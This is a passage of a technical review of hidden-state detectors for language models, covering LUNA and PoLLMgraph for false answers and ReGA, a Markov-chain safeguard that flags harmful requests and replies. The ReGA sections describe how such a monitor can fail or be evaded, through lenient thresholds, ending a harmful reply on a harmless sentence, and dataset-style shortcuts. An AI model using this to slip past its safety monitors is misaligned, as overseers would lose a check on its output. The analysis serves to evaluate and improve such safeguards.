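Song and colleagues suggest that users choose a setting by measuring the quality of the abstraction. They calculate twelve metrics for each setting. Six of these, including succinctness, coverage, sensitivity and the perplexity gap, describe the Markov model, and the other six describe the scores attached to it. The user picks the metrics that have correlated well with AUROC, combines them and takes the setting that ranks highest.

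On six of the ten combinations, the chosen setting matched the best AUROC. These include two where the choice matters a great deal, HumanEval (0.90, against a mean of 0.69) and unusual style on Llama2 (0.85, against 0.63). Three choices fell short:

| Task | Model | Mean | Chosen setting | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual style | Alpaca | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| Adversarial changes | Alpaca | 0.59 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
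| TruthfulQA | Llama2 | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

Song and colleagues describe the setting chosen for TruthfulQA on Llama2 as one of the five best, but it is not in their list of the top five, where the lowest score is 0.68. Its score is only 0.01 better than the mean.

The paper contains an error in its result for the remaining combination, adversarial changes on Llama2. It gives the chosen setting an AUROC of 0.85, but elsewhere reports 0.80 as the highest score of any setting on this task. The list of top settings also gives 0.80, so that is the more credible maximum. The 0.85 may have been copied from the result for unusual style on the same model. The chosen setting's actual score is still unclear, because its description fits three grids, which scored 0.80, 0.72 and 0.71.

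A larger problem is that the most useful metric, semantic preciseness, comes close to measuring detection performance itself. It compares the abstraction's scores for test texts with their actual labels. A true answer labelled 1 with a mean state score of 0.8 has an error of 0.2, and a false answer labelled 0 with a mean state score of 0.3 has an error of 0.3. When both kinds of error are small, true answers score high and false ones score low, which also produces a high AUROC. The correlations between preciseness and AUROC, which range from 0.81 to 1.00, are therefore unsurprising.

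The other metrics are less reliable. For detecting false answers, Song and colleagues recommend preciseness together with succinctness, the perplexity gap and semantic entropy, which measures how unpredictable the scores are along a trace. They say all four correlate strongly and consistently with AUROC, but for TruthfulQA on Alpaca, the correlations for the last three are only 0.02, −0.08 and −0.07.

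Like the perplexity gap, preciseness requires labelled examples. A user who has them could measure each setting's AUROC on those examples and keep the best setting, so it is unclear what the metrics add.

The test of the method is also circular. Song and colleagues used the AUROCs to find which metrics work, then showed that those metrics pick settings with high AUROCs on the same tasks. A fair test would be to choose the metrics using some tasks and apply them to others. It would be even simpler to choose the setting using half of the labelled texts and report its AUROC on the other half.

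### Plain chains and hidden Markov models

All the settings in the ten top-five lists use a plain Markov chain, even though three-quarters of the settings tested were HMMs. If the type of model made no difference, the chance that a given list would contain only plain chains would be about 1 in 1,200. In a further experiment, Song and colleagues averaged five runs of each configuration, and plain chains again had a higher mean AUROC than HMMs on every task.

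Song and colleagues think a plain Markov chain captures the language model's behaviour more accurately than a hidden Markov model because it counts transitions directly. They also say the hidden Markov model's extra layer of states may lose information.

Direct counting cannot explain most of the results, because six of the ten combinations involve false answers, and the plain chain's score for those does not use the transition probabilities. More accurate transitions could help only with unusual and altered inputs.

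Poor fitting may also explain the HMMs' results, since a bad initial guess can spoil a run of Baum–Welch and averaging five runs does not remove the bad ones. A much smaller HMM might also do better, as all those tested had 100, 200 or 400 latent states. PoLLMgraph's results favour the HMM, which is another reason not to generalise from LUNA's.

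## How does PoLLMgraph detect hallucinated answers?

PoLLMgraph, built by a team that partly overlaps with LUNA's, detects only false answers. Its two versions, a plain Markov chain and a hidden Markov model, both estimate the probability that an answer is false by comparing the answer's trace with traces of answers known to be true or false. The hidden Markov model did better than the plain chain, the opposite of LUNA's result on the same benchmark.

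### One chain for true answers, one for false

The plain version uses Bayes' theorem to compare a chain fitted to true answers with one fitted to false answers. In the earlier three-state example, with add-one smoothing, a new answer might give the trace AACB.

| Transition | Probability, true chain | Probability, false chain | False ÷ true |
|---|---|---|---|
| A → A | 4/9 | 2/7 | 0.64 |
| A → C | 1/9 | 4/7 | 5.14 |
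| C → B | 1/3 | 3/7 | 1.29 |
| Whole trace | 4/243 | 24/343 | 4.25 |

The trace is 4.25 times as probable under the false chain as under the true one. If true and false answers are equally common, the probability that this answer is false is 4.25 / 5.25, or about 81%. Nearly all the evidence comes from the move from A to C, which every false reference answer made and no true one did.

Multiplying the ratios, unlike LUNA's averaging, keeps a long stretch of ordinary text from diluting the effect of one suspicious transition. A transition that is equally common in true and false answers has a ratio of 1, so it leaves the product unchanged.

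Multiplying the transition ratios makes the estimate overconfident, because neighbouring tokens carry much of the same information and the product counts some evidence many times. If each of the 49 transitions in a 50-token answer favours "false" by a ratio of only 1.1, the product is about 107 and the estimated probability that the answer is false exceeds 99%.

The share of false answers in the reference data sets the starting odds that an answer is false. If two-thirds of the reference answers were false, the example answer would have a 0.89 probability of being false instead of 0.81. Changing the share multiplies every answer's odds by the same factor, so it doesn't affect the ranking or the AUROC.

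### The hidden Markov version

The second version uses the Baum–Welch algorithm to fit a single HMM to all the reference traces, true and false, without using their labels. The Viterbi algorithm then finds the most likely sequence of latent states for each trace, just as "hot, cold, hot" was the most likely weather behind the diary 3, 1, 3. Zhu and colleagues count how often each latent state occurs in true answers and in false ones, which gives P(s | y), the probability of latent state s given the label y.

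To score a new trace, they start from a sum over all possible sequences of latent states:

P(y | o<sub>1</sub>, …, o<sub>n</sub>) ∝ Σ P(y) P(s<sub>0</sub> | y) ∏<sub>t=1</sub><sup>n</sup> P(s<sub>t</sub> | s<sub>t−1</sub>, y) P(o<sub>t</sub> | s<sub>t</sub>, y).

They then simplify it by assuming that a latent state depends only on the label, and that an abstract state depends only on the latent state behind it. The sum then splits into one factor per token:

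P(y | o<sub>1</sub>, …, o<sub>n</sub>) ∝ P(y) ∏<sub>t=1</sub><sup>n</sup> Σ<sub>s</sub> P(s | y) P(o<sub>t</sub> | s),

which no longer contains any transition probabilities.

Suppose Baum–Welch has found two latent states, X and Y, in the example. The two are equally likely at the start, and each persists from one token to the next with probability 0.7. X emits A, B and C with probabilities 0.5, 0.45 and 0.05, and Y emits them with probabilities 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. Viterbi assigns all twelve tokens of the true answers to X. It decodes the false answers ACCB and ACBC as XYYY, and AACC as XXYY, so four of their tokens belong to X and eight to Y.

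In a true answer, the probability of emitting A is therefore 0.5. In a false one it is 1/3 × 0.5 + 2/3 × 0.2 = 0.3. The other abstract states work the same way:

| Abstract state | Probability if true | Probability if false | False ÷ true |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.45 | 0.28 | 0.63 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.42 | 8.33 |

For AACB the ratios multiply to 0.60 × 0.60 × 8.33 × 0.63 ≈ 1.89, so the answer is false with probability 0.65.

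The HMM version makes better use of scarce labels. Two plain 250-state Markov chains have 125,000 transition probabilities in total, and each chain learns only from answers with its own label. The HMM learns its transition and emission probabilities from all the traces, regardless of label. With 100 latent states, only 200 of its parameters depend on the labels.

PoLLMgraph's default sizes (1,024 components, 250 abstract states and 100 latent states) can only apply to the version with a Gaussian mixture. A grid in 1,024 dimensions would have about 10<sup>308</sup> cells even with two intervals per dimension, so the grid versions must have used other settings, which Zhu and colleagues do not give.

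### Results on four models

Zhu and colleagues tested the detector on Llama-13B, Alpaca-13B, Vicuna-13B and Llama2-13B, all released in 2023. The models answered questions from TruthfulQA and the question-answering part of HaluEval, which has 10,000 questions. The detector had to identify the false answers. The table shows the lowest and highest AUROC across the four models.

| Detector | TruthfulQA | HaluEval |
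|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | 0.52–0.54 | 0.55–0.58 |
| SelfCheck | 0.60–0.65 | 0.62–0.67 |
| Latent Activation | 0.59–0.65 | 0.55–0.61 |
| ITI | 0.62–0.67 | 0.62–0.64 |
| Internal State | 0.64–0.67 | 0.62–0.65 |
| PoLLMgraph, plain chain, grid | 0.64–0.69 | 0.62–0.69 |
| PoLLMgraph, plain chain, Gaussian mixture | 0.71–0.73 | 0.62–0.68 |
| PoLLMgraph, HMM, grid | 0.84–0.87 | 0.71–0.75 |
| PoLLMgraph, HMM, Gaussian mixture | 0.83–0.88 | 0.71–0.74 |

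The first five rows are earlier methods. Uncertainty measures how spread out the model's next-token probabilities are. SelfCheck has the model answer the same question 20 more times and checks whether the answers agree. The other three are probes on the last layer's hidden state at the final token. ITI uses logistic regression, Internal State uses a small neural network, and Latent Activation looks for a direction that gives a statement and its negation opposite truth values.

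On TruthfulQA, the HMM beats the best of the five earlier methods by 0.18 to 0.22, depending on the model. On HaluEval, it leads by only 0.05 to 0.11, which Zhu and colleagues describe as around 0.1.

They also write that all their variants outperform the other methods that use hidden states. This is true of the HMMs but not of the plain chains. On TruthfulQA with Llama-13B, the grid chain scores 0.64, while ITI and Internal State both score 0.67. On HaluEval with Vicuna-13B, the two plain chains score 0.62 and 0.64, below Internal State's 0.65.

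A stronger competitor, reverse validation (Yang, Sun and Wan, 2023), appears only in the appendix. It works from the text alone and scores 0.69 to 0.76 on TruthfulQA with the same four models, about as well as the plain chain with a Gaussian mixture. Against this method, the HMM's lead shrinks to between 0.12 and 0.15.

PoLLMgraph uses the hidden states of every token in the answer, while the probes use the hidden state of only one token. Some of the HMM's lead over the probes may therefore come from the extra tokens rather than from the HMM itself.

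### How many labelled answers does it need?

Labelling is expensive, because someone has to check each answer. Zhu and colleagues therefore varied the share of TruthfulQA they used as reference data. A tenth comes to 82 answers. (They give the size of the dataset as 873 questions in one place and 817 in another, but only 817 fits this figure.)

| Share used as reference data | PoLLMgraph, HMM | Internal State | Latent Activation | ITI |
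|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| 15% | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| 25% | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| 50% | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| 75% | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.77 |

PoLLMgraph beats Internal State by 0.18 with 82 labelled answers and by 0.05 with about 613. A probe on a 13-billion-parameter model has 5,120 inputs but gets only one example per answer, so 82 answers give it very little to learn from, while PoLLMgraph gets an example from every token. Its advantage over a probe is therefore greatest when a user has only a few dozen labels.

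Chance in the test set cannot explain the larger gap. If half of the remaining 735 answers were false, an AUROC of 0.85 would have a standard error of about 0.014. The gap at 75% is less certain because only about 204 answers are left for testing, which raises the standard errors to between 0.02 and 0.03. Chance also affects which 82 answers end up in the reference set. Zhu and colleagues give one score per setting, so it is unclear how much another draw would change the result.

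This experiment also contains a labelling mistake. Zhu and colleagues say they used Alpaca-13B, but the probes' scores at 10% exactly match those for Llama-13B in the main results. The HMM with a Gaussian mixture scored 0.85 on both models, so its score doesn't show which one they used.

The 82 answers were enough when they came from the same mix of topics as the test questions. With reference answers from other topics, the AUROC fell to around 0.7. Scores were also lower across datasets and on T5-11B, which has a different architecture.

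Detection also improved with more abstract states and more principal components. Zhu and colleagues stopped at 250 states, citing limited computing resources, so more states might improve detection further. Both experiments used TruthfulQA, the benchmark with the highest scores. If Zhu and colleagues also used these experiments to choose the default settings, that could partly explain why the lead is smaller on HaluEval, though the two datasets differ in many other ways.

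### The judge that supplies the labels

TruthfulQA includes expert-written lists of correct and incorrect answers, but the tested models write their own. To label the models' answers, Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned a 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 on the whole dataset and had it classify each answer as a hallucination or not.

The PoLLMgraph paper describes the reference data as manually labelled, but it also says that this judge labelled the answers for Internal State, which was trained on the same reference data as PoLLMgraph. So the judge probably labelled the 82 reference answers as well as the test answers. If so, the detector scores higher when it repeats the judge's systematic mistakes.

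Random mistakes by the judge would instead lower the measured AUROC. If true and false answers were equally common and the judge mislabelled a random tenth of them, even a perfect detector would score only 0.90. PoLLMgraph's 0.88 on Llama2-13B is close to that limit, so either the judge is more accurate than this or the detector has learned some of the judge's errors. Having people label a few hundred test answers would show which.

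### Where it fails

Zhu and colleagues print eleven of Alpaca-13B's answers to TruthfulQA questions, with a hallucination score for every word. The HMM classifies six correctly, raises two false alarms and misses three false answers. These are the five errors:

| Subject of the question | Alpaca's answer | Label | Prediction | Highest word score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Napoleon's height | About average for his time | True | False | 0.74 |
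| Eating watermelon seeds | Generally harmless, but may feel unpleasant | True | False | 0.96 |
| Something the government is lying about | The existence of UFOs and extraterrestrials | False | True | 0.02 |
| A truth that scientists cover up | The universe consists of parallel universes | False | True | 0.02 |
| A fact that only Trump fans know | Barack Obama was born in Kenya | False | True | 0.03 |

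The detector misses the three false answers by a wide margin, as no word in any of them scores above 0.03. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the detector classes answers to such open-ended questions as normal, and that unusual combinations of words, such as "eating watermelon seeds", trigger false alarms.

Both kinds of error would make sense if the detector partly measured how familiar a text is to the language model. The claim about Kenya is a well-known conspiracy theory, so it probably appears many times in the training data. Measuring familiarity would be a weakness on a benchmark of common misconceptions. But an AUROC of 0.85 means the detector ranks most pairs of answers correctly, and five errors chosen for illustration cannot show how common this pattern is.

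Zhu and colleagues also say that the word scores typically match human intuition when the prediction is correct. The examples only weakly support this. In one, Alpaca writes that Joe Biden was sworn in on January 20, 2009. Only the year is wrong, but it scores 0.11, while "January" scores 0.56 and "20" scores 0.63. In another, Alpaca writes that Obama is 44 years old and was born in 1964. Both the age and the birth year are wrong, but the words giving his age score between 0.51 and 0.67, while the birth year scores 0.01.

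The model uses each hidden state to choose the next token, so a high score just before a mistake might still be informative. That could explain the score for "20" but not the one for "January". Zhu and colleagues define the scores as a scaled version of P(s | false), which is high for any latent state that is common in false answers, even if it is just as common in true ones. Dividing by P(s | true) would better show which words suggest that the answer is false.

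### The conflict with LUNA

In LUNA, Song and colleagues ranked settings on TruthfulQA, and the five best for each model all used a plain Markov chain. The fifth-best scored 0.70 on Alpaca-7B and 0.68 on Llama2-7B, so none of the HMMs they ranked can have scored higher. PoLLMgraph's HMMs score at least 0.85 on Alpaca-13B and 0.87 on Llama2-13B. The gap is at least 0.15 for Alpaca and 0.19 for Llama2, even though LUNA's figures are the best of many settings.

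LUNA and PoLLMgraph report similar scores for plain Markov chains. LUNA's best scores are 0.71 and 0.69, and PoLLMgraph's plain chain with a Gaussian mixture scores 0.71 to 0.73. The conflict between their results is therefore almost entirely about the HMM.

Zhu and colleagues do not cite LUNA or compare their results with it, although the two papers share authors. The table lists the differences that might explain the conflict.

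| Difference | LUNA | PoLLMgraph | Evidence on whether it matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models for TruthfulQA | Alpaca-7B, Llama2-7B | Four models with 13 billion parameters | Indirect: plain chains also did best on CodeLlama-13B in LUNA |
| Principal components, for clusters | 512, 1,024 or 2,048 | 1,024 | LUNA tested PoLLMgraph's value |
| Abstract states, for clusters | 200, 400 or 600 | 250 | LUNA tested values on either side |
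| Latent states | 100, 200 or 400 | 100 | LUNA tested PoLLMgraph's value |
| Amount of reference data | Not given for TruthfulQA | 82 answers by default | PoLLMgraph's score rises only from 0.85 to 0.89 with more data |
| Link between labels and latent states | Not described | Viterbi decoding, then counting by label | None |
| Score for the whole answer | Average of state scores | Product of probabilities for each label | None |

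Size settings are unlikely to explain the difference, since some of LUNA's HMMs had almost the same dimensions as PoLLMgraph's. The choice of language models is not a convincing explanation either. Larger models might have hidden states that separate true from false answers more clearly, but that should also help the plain Markov chains, which score about the same in both papers. Both teams also used a fine-tuned GPT-3 as the judge.

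The remaining possibility is that the detectors differ in how they turn a fitted HMM into a score. Song and colleagues explain how they assign scores to abstract states, but not how they use the latent states in the calculation. If they scored each latent state with a cruder method than Viterbi decoding, or averaged away useful differences, their HMMs could do badly even with well-fitted tables.

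Answer length might also help PoLLMgraph detect false answers if those in TruthfulQA tend to be longer or shorter than true ones. PoLLMgraph multiplies one factor per token, so longer answers can get more extreme scores, while LUNA's average removes most of the effect of length.

Neither explanation is fully satisfying. If transition probabilities are left out, the logarithm of PoLLMgraph's HMM score is also a sum of evidence from each token, much like the sum of state scores in LUNA's rule for false answers. A difference of 0.15 or more is a lot to attribute to how each method adds up its evidence.

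Neither paper runs the obvious experiment of fitting one HMM to one set of traces and scoring it both ways, or tests whether the choice of layer or the starting guess for Baum–Welch affects the comparison. For now, only PoLLMgraph supports the finding that HMMs are better for detecting false answers.

### Later work

Zhu and colleagues have published their code and data, but no other team appears to have reported rerunning PoLLMgraph. The closest later paper, *HD-NDEs* (2025), cites PoLLMgraph but does not test it. *HD-NDEs* is also not fully independent of PoLLMgraph, because both papers list the Technical University of Munich and the Fraunhofer institute FOKUS among their affiliations.

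Its detector also uses the whole trace and keeps 1,024 principal components, but it fits a neural differential equation instead of a Markov model. This method treats the trace as a continuous path and uses a neural network trained to predict how the path moves.

The most relevant result concerns one of PoLLMgraph's baselines. *HD-NDEs* tests the same type of probe as Internal State, under its original name, SAPLMA. Three of the language models appear in both papers:

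| Model | Probe in PoLLMgraph | Probe in HD-NDEs | PoLLMgraph's HMM, Gaussian mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-13B | 0.64 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Vicuna-13B | 0.65 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| Llama2-13B | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

The simple probe in *HD-NDEs* does about as well on TruthfulQA as the HMM did in *PoLLMgraph*. This does not refute PoLLMgraph, because the tests differ. *HD-NDEs* uses prepared answers instead of the models' own, and for each question it picks the correct and incorrect answers that differ most in wording. This makes the task easier for a probe.

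In a harder test from the same paper, GPT-4o reverses the meaning of a statement by changing very few words, such as by negating "The earth orbits the sun". The probe's AUROC is only 0.52 to 0.69, while one version of the differential-equation detector scores 0.66 to 0.88. The gap supports PoLLMgraph's premise that checking only the final token can miss an error in the middle of a sentence, though the test doesn't involve Markov models. The results also show that the choice of answers can change a probe's score by 0.2 or more, as much as PoLLMgraph's lead on TruthfulQA.

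Checks on other detectors suggest a rerun would be worthwhile. Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025) found in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* that the leading method's performance on the RAGTruth dataset came largely from a spurious correlation. Once they controlled for it, the method did no better than a linear probe.

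## How does ReGA flag harmful requests and replies?

ReGA uses the same method to detect requests that a model should refuse and replies that it should not give. Wei and two colleagues at Peking University published it in July 2026 at FSE, a software engineering conference. They argue that ReGA's default of 32 abstract states is enough for detecting harm alone, and that a Markov chain needs hundreds or more, as in LUNA, only if it has to cover every kind of abnormal text.

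### Building the chain

The default reference data consist of 640 texts: 256 harmless requests, 256 harmless requests with their replies, 64 harmful requests, and 64 harmful requests with their replies. The harmless texts come from Alpaca, a dataset of everyday instructions, such as a request to name the three primary colours. The harmful texts come from AdvBench, a dataset of openly harmful instructions, such as a request for a script that exploits software vulnerabilities.

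ReGA compresses each middle-layer hidden state to eight numbers and clusters the results into the 32 abstract states. The published formulas appear to use only the hidden state at each text's last token for these steps. If so, each abstract state is based on about 20 reference texts.

Because 80% of the reference texts are harmless, a high state score is weaker evidence of harmlessness than a low score is of harm. A harmless text is only about three times as likely as a harmful one to reach a state that scores 0.92, while a harmful text is about 29 times as likely as a harmless one to reach a state that scores 0.12.

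ReGA estimates the transition probabilities from the 512 harmless texts alone, this time token by token. Wei and colleagues reason that harmful text will produce transitions that are rare in harmless text, so a low probability is a warning. With 32 states, ReGA has only 1,024 probabilities to estimate. If the harmless texts average 20 tokens, they supply 9,728 transitions, or nine to ten per probability, so ReGA largely avoids the data shortage that affects chains with 250 states. The estimates are least reliable for transitions out of harmful states, which harmless texts seldom reach.

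### From a trace to a decision

LUNA averages over the whole trace, but ReGA looks only at the last m tokens. It adds up their m state scores and the m − 1 transition probabilities between them:

p = Σ<sub>k=0</sub><sup>m−1</sup> u(o<sub>n−k</sub>) + Σ<sub>k=1</sub><sup>m−1</sup> P(o<sub>n−k+1</sub> | o<sub>n−k</sub>),

where o<sub>n</sub> is the abstract state at the last token. A higher total means a safer text. The default is m = 3, so the total cannot exceed 3 + 2 = 5.

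Checking only the last hidden states is reasonable for a request, because attention lets them draw on everything before them. It is riskier for a long reply. A reply that gives dangerous instructions and then closes with a friendly sentence might end in a harmless state. Wei and colleagues do not test this case.

They suggest two thresholds, both calculated from the reference data:

- The maximal-accuracy threshold classifies the most reference texts correctly.
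- The minimal-false-alarm threshold is the lowest score of any harmless reference text, so none of those texts would trigger an alarm. It usually lets more harmful texts through.

The minimal-false-alarm threshold depends on a single text, so one unusual harmless example with a very low score is enough to make the detector far too lenient.

ReGA returns a standard refusal if the request scores too low. Otherwise the model writes a reply, and the user sees it only if the request and reply together also score high enough. In the experiments, a conversation's score is therefore the lower of the two. The second check catches some harmful requests that the first misses, but it can also flag harmless requests that the first let through.

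### A worked case

Wei and colleagues print the trace of the request for a script that exploits software vulnerabilities, as processed by Vicuna-7B. These are its last five tokens:

| Token | State score | Probability of the next transition |
|---|---|---|
| Fifth from the end | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| Fourth from the end | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| Third from the end | 0.92 | 0.01 |
| Second from the end | 0.12 | 0.00 |
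| Last | 0.12 | – |

The state scores add up to 3.00 and the transition probabilities to 1.77, for a total of 4.77 (rounded to 4.8 in the paper). This is below both the minimal-false-alarm threshold for this model, 5.27, and the maximal-accuracy threshold, 5.34, so ReGA rejects the request under either one. The trace is in a state typical of harmless text, then goes through a transition that almost never occurs in harmless text and ends in a state typical of harmful text.

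Wei and colleagues say they used five states in this calculation, instead of the default three, to make the example easier to read. The thresholds must also belong to the five-state version, because one is 5.27 and a three-state score cannot exceed 5. With three states, this request would score 0.92 + 0.12 + 0.12 + 0.01 + 0.00 = 1.17.

They print three more cases:

| Request | State scores | Transitions | Total | Decision |
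|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three tips for staying healthy | 4.5 | 2.0 | 6.5 | Safe |
| How to sing a song without drawing attention | 4.5 | 1.5 | 6.0 | Safe |
| A harmful request disguised as a simulation game | 4.0 | 1.0 | 5.0 | Unsafe |

The singing question contains two rare transitions, with probabilities of 0.01 and 0.02, but passes because all its states look harmless. Its transition total is 1.5, lower than the software request's 1.8, so a detector that used only transitions would have ranked the two in the wrong order.

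### Results on Alpaca and AdvBench

For the main test, Wei and colleagues ran further texts from Alpaca and AdvBench through six models with about 7 billion parameters each. All six model families date from 2023.

| Model | AUROC, requests | AUROC, conversations | Accuracy on requests, maximal-accuracy threshold | Accuracy on requests, minimal-false-alarm threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 0.983 | 0.984 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
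| Llama 2 | 0.996 | 1.000 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Qwen | 0.998 | 1.000 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Mistral | 0.998 | 1.000 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Koala | 0.890 | 0.925 | 0.92 | 0.61 |
| Baichuan | 0.985 | 1.000 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| Average | 0.975 | 0.985 | 0.97 | 0.91 |

These scores are far above the 0.6 to 0.9 that LUNA and PoLLMgraph reach on false answers. Openly harmful requests are probably much easier to recognise than false answers, because the harm is usually visible in the words, while a wrong date can't be recognised from its wording.

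Koala is the exception, and its accuracy of 0.61 at the minimal-false-alarm threshold shows how fragile that threshold can be. If half the test requests were harmful and nearly all the harmless ones passed, the detector caught only about 22% of the harmful ones. Wei and colleagues suggest that Koala's hidden states represent concepts such as safety poorly. This is a guess based on one weak model, which ranks low in general ability but not in its resistance to harmful requests.

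The harmful half of the test set is probably smaller than stated, and it may mix two kinds of text. Wei and colleagues report sampling 1,000 texts from each dataset, but *Representation Engineering* (2023), which also draws on AdvBench, uses a set of 500 harmful instructions. *Keep Calm and Avoid Harmful Content* (2025) reaches 1,000 only by adding 500 malicious prompts from a separate category. Even then, removing the 64 requests in the reference data would leave at most 936.

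### Sensitivity to settings

Wei and colleagues varied the main settings on Vicuna and measured the AUROC for requests each time.

| What they varied | Values | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of reference data | 128 to 1,024 harmless texts, 32 to 128 harmful ones | 0.964 to 0.996 |
| Size of the abstraction | 2 to 16 directions, 8 to 64 states | 0.870 to 0.999 |
| Random start of K-means | 5 runs | 0.965 to 1.000 |

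In the last row, restarting K-means with nothing else changed moves the score by up to 0.035, which makes the other rows hard to interpret. The default configuration scores 0.983, 0.992 and 0.996 in three different tables. Wei and colleagues recommend four harmless texts for every harmful one, but the differences between the ratios they tried are no larger than this random variation. K-means hardly affects the result on Llama 2 and Qwen, so repeating the experiment on those models would be more informative.

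A few combinations of directions and states score clearly lower, including 16 directions with 16 states (0.870, the lowest) and 8 directions with 8 states (0.926). Using more directions requires more states. The highest score, 0.999, comes from 32 states in two directions, so this test doesn't require the default eight directions.

The choice of layer matters more. Averaged over the models, the AUROC for requests is 0.632 at the first layer, 0.876 a quarter of the way up, 0.975 in the middle, 0.965 at three-quarters and 0.930 at the last layer. This supports using the middle layer, although Qwen does equally well at the last layer.

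For Llama 2 and Qwen, the first layer gives exactly 0.500, which suggests that every request received the same score. This would happen if all requests end with the same formatting tokens, because a first-layer hidden state mostly reflects its own token. In that case, the three tokens that ReGA scores may not be words of the request. Their hidden states at higher layers could still carry information about the request, because attention brings in information from earlier tokens.

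Wei and colleagues also tested ReGA on versions of Vicuna, Llama 2 and Qwen with 13 or 14 billion parameters. The AUROCs were 0.980, 0.992 and 0.995 for requests, and 0.990, 0.998 and 0.990 for conversations. Compared with the smaller models, only Vicuna's conversation score improved, and the other five scores fell slightly. Wei and colleagues describe the larger models as comparable or slightly better, and suggest that larger models represent safety more prominently. All the differences are small, so the results show that the method still works at this size, but don't show that it works better.

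### Cost and other safeguards

Building ReGA's abstraction took 42 seconds. Scoring a request takes about 0.01 seconds, since the language model has to compute the hidden states anyway, while asking the same model to judge whether a request is safe took 2.86 seconds.

Wei and colleagues compared ReGA with four alternatives on two datasets outside the reference data. HarmBench contains harmful requests, and Chat 1M contains real chatbot conversations, which they treat as harmless. The table gives averages over the six models, using the threshold that maximizes accuracy for each method that has one.

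| Safeguard | HarmBench requests caught | Chat 1M requests accepted | Seconds per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReGA | 81% | 97% | 0.01 |
| Probe (a small neural network) | 56% | 99% | 0.01 |
| General-purpose Markov chain, as in LUNA | 21% | 87% | 0.01 |
| Asking the model itself | 50% | 64% | 2.86 |
| Perplexity filter | 4% | 89% | 0.01 |

The perplexity filter flags text to which the model assigns low probability. It can catch attacks that add strings of gibberish, but HarmBench requests are ordinary English, so its low score is expected.

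According to Wei and colleagues, the general-purpose chain does badly because its states describe text of all kinds, and few have much to do with harm. This supports their case for building the abstraction from examples of what it is meant to detect.

The paper's claim that ReGA consistently outperforms the alternatives is too strong. The probe accepts slightly more ordinary requests than ReGA, and on Mistral it catches slightly more harmful ones (89% against 86%). The probe's false-alarm rate is 1% and ReGA's is 3%, so a stricter threshold might close part of the gap on HarmBench. Reporting an AUROC for each method would have avoided this problem.

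Wei and colleagues attribute ReGA's lead over the probe to the transitions between states, which the probe cannot use because its input is a single hidden state. The comparison cannot confirm this, because the two methods also differ in clustering and in the number of tokens they use.

The results for asking the model itself vary widely. Baichuan caught none of the HarmBench requests, while Koala caught 99% but accepted only 31% of the ordinary ones. The 2023 models were weak judges, and the wording of the question may also have affected the results. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) put the same kind of question to three newer models, Gemma 3 (4 billion parameters), Llama 3.1 (8 billion) and Qwen 2.5 (14 billion). They recognised between 96.5% and 99.5% of HarmBench requests as harmful and accepted at least 99.8% of the requests from Alpaca and Dolly, two collections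 of everyday instructions. ReGA would still be much faster than such a judge, but its advantage in accuracy may be limited to old models.

### Harm or the style of a dataset?

In both the reference texts and the main test, all harmless texts come from Alpaca and all harmful ones from AdvBench. Any feature that distinguishes the two datasets therefore also predicts the label. AdvBench requests tend to follow a few patterns, such as an order to write or explain something, so a detector could reach a high AUROC by recognising those patterns without detecting harm.

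PCA and K-means don't use the labels, so the main PCA directions may reflect the length or phrasing of the texts as easily as their harmfulness.

Hidden states contain enough information to identify which dataset a text came from. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained a classifier to pick a text's source from 18 datasets using hidden states alone, and it was right 89% of the time. A linear probe for malicious requests scored an AUROC of 0.996 when its training and test texts came from the same datasets, but 0.912 when each test dataset was left out of the training data.

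The most direct evidence comes from *False Sense of Security*, whose lead authors include Zeming Wei, the first author of ReGA. Wang and colleagues trained probes on Alpaca and AdvBench, the same two datasets that ReGA uses. On three models, the probes classified at least 99% of the original texts correctly. The researchers then had GPT-4o replace the harmful words in each AdvBench request with harmless ones while keeping the sentence structure, so a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes classified only 21% to 26% of the rewritten requests as harmless.

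When GPT-4o rephrased the same harmless requests to avoid the AdvBench patterns, the share recognised as harmless rose to between 83% and 99.8%. Only the phrasing had changed, so it must have caused most of the false alarms. A classifier that only counts words and short phrases was also nearly as accurate as the probes on the original datasets, usually scoring above 95%.

One limit of the experiment is that GPT-4o was told to pick replacements that resemble the original words, which probably made some of the requests odd. Another is that the probes' training data contained no harmless requests phrased like those in AdvBench, so nothing in it discouraged the shortcut. The results therefore show that a detector fitted to these two datasets can ignore information about harm, but not that hidden states lack it.

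Another result suggests that ReGA has the same weakness as probes. When Wang and colleagues plotted the hidden states using PCA, the harmful requests and their harmless rewrites fell into the same region on all three models. ReGA tends to give vectors that are close together after PCA the same abstract state, and so the same score. It keeps more directions than a plot can show and uses a different layer, so the overlap could be smaller in ReGA. But its own results make this unlikely, because two directions were enough for an AUROC of 0.999.

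A detector could also separate harmful conversations from harmless ones by the reply's opening alone, if the other AdvBench replies are like the one in the example that Wei and colleagues print. That reply consists only of an agreeable opening, "Sure, here is a script", and a repetition of the request, with no actual script. The Alpaca replies are real answers. The conversation score also includes the request score, so the AUROC of 0.985 is weak evidence that ReGA can recognise a harmful reply.

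Several of the ReGA experiments are relevant to the problem of style. Wei and colleagues replaced AdvBench with JailbreakBench, another set of harmful requests, in the reference data. The average AUROC for requests on three models barely changed, from 0.992 to 0.991. Replacing Alpaca with Chat 1M lowered it to 0.977. They do not say whether they also changed the test texts. If they did, the result shows only that other pairs of datasets are also easy to tell apart. Otherwise, ReGA can detect AdvBench requests without any in its reference data, but the two harmful datasets may share the same phrasing. The probes that Wang and colleagues trained on Alpaca and JailbreakBench did even worse on harmless rewrites, classifying only 8% or 9% correctly.

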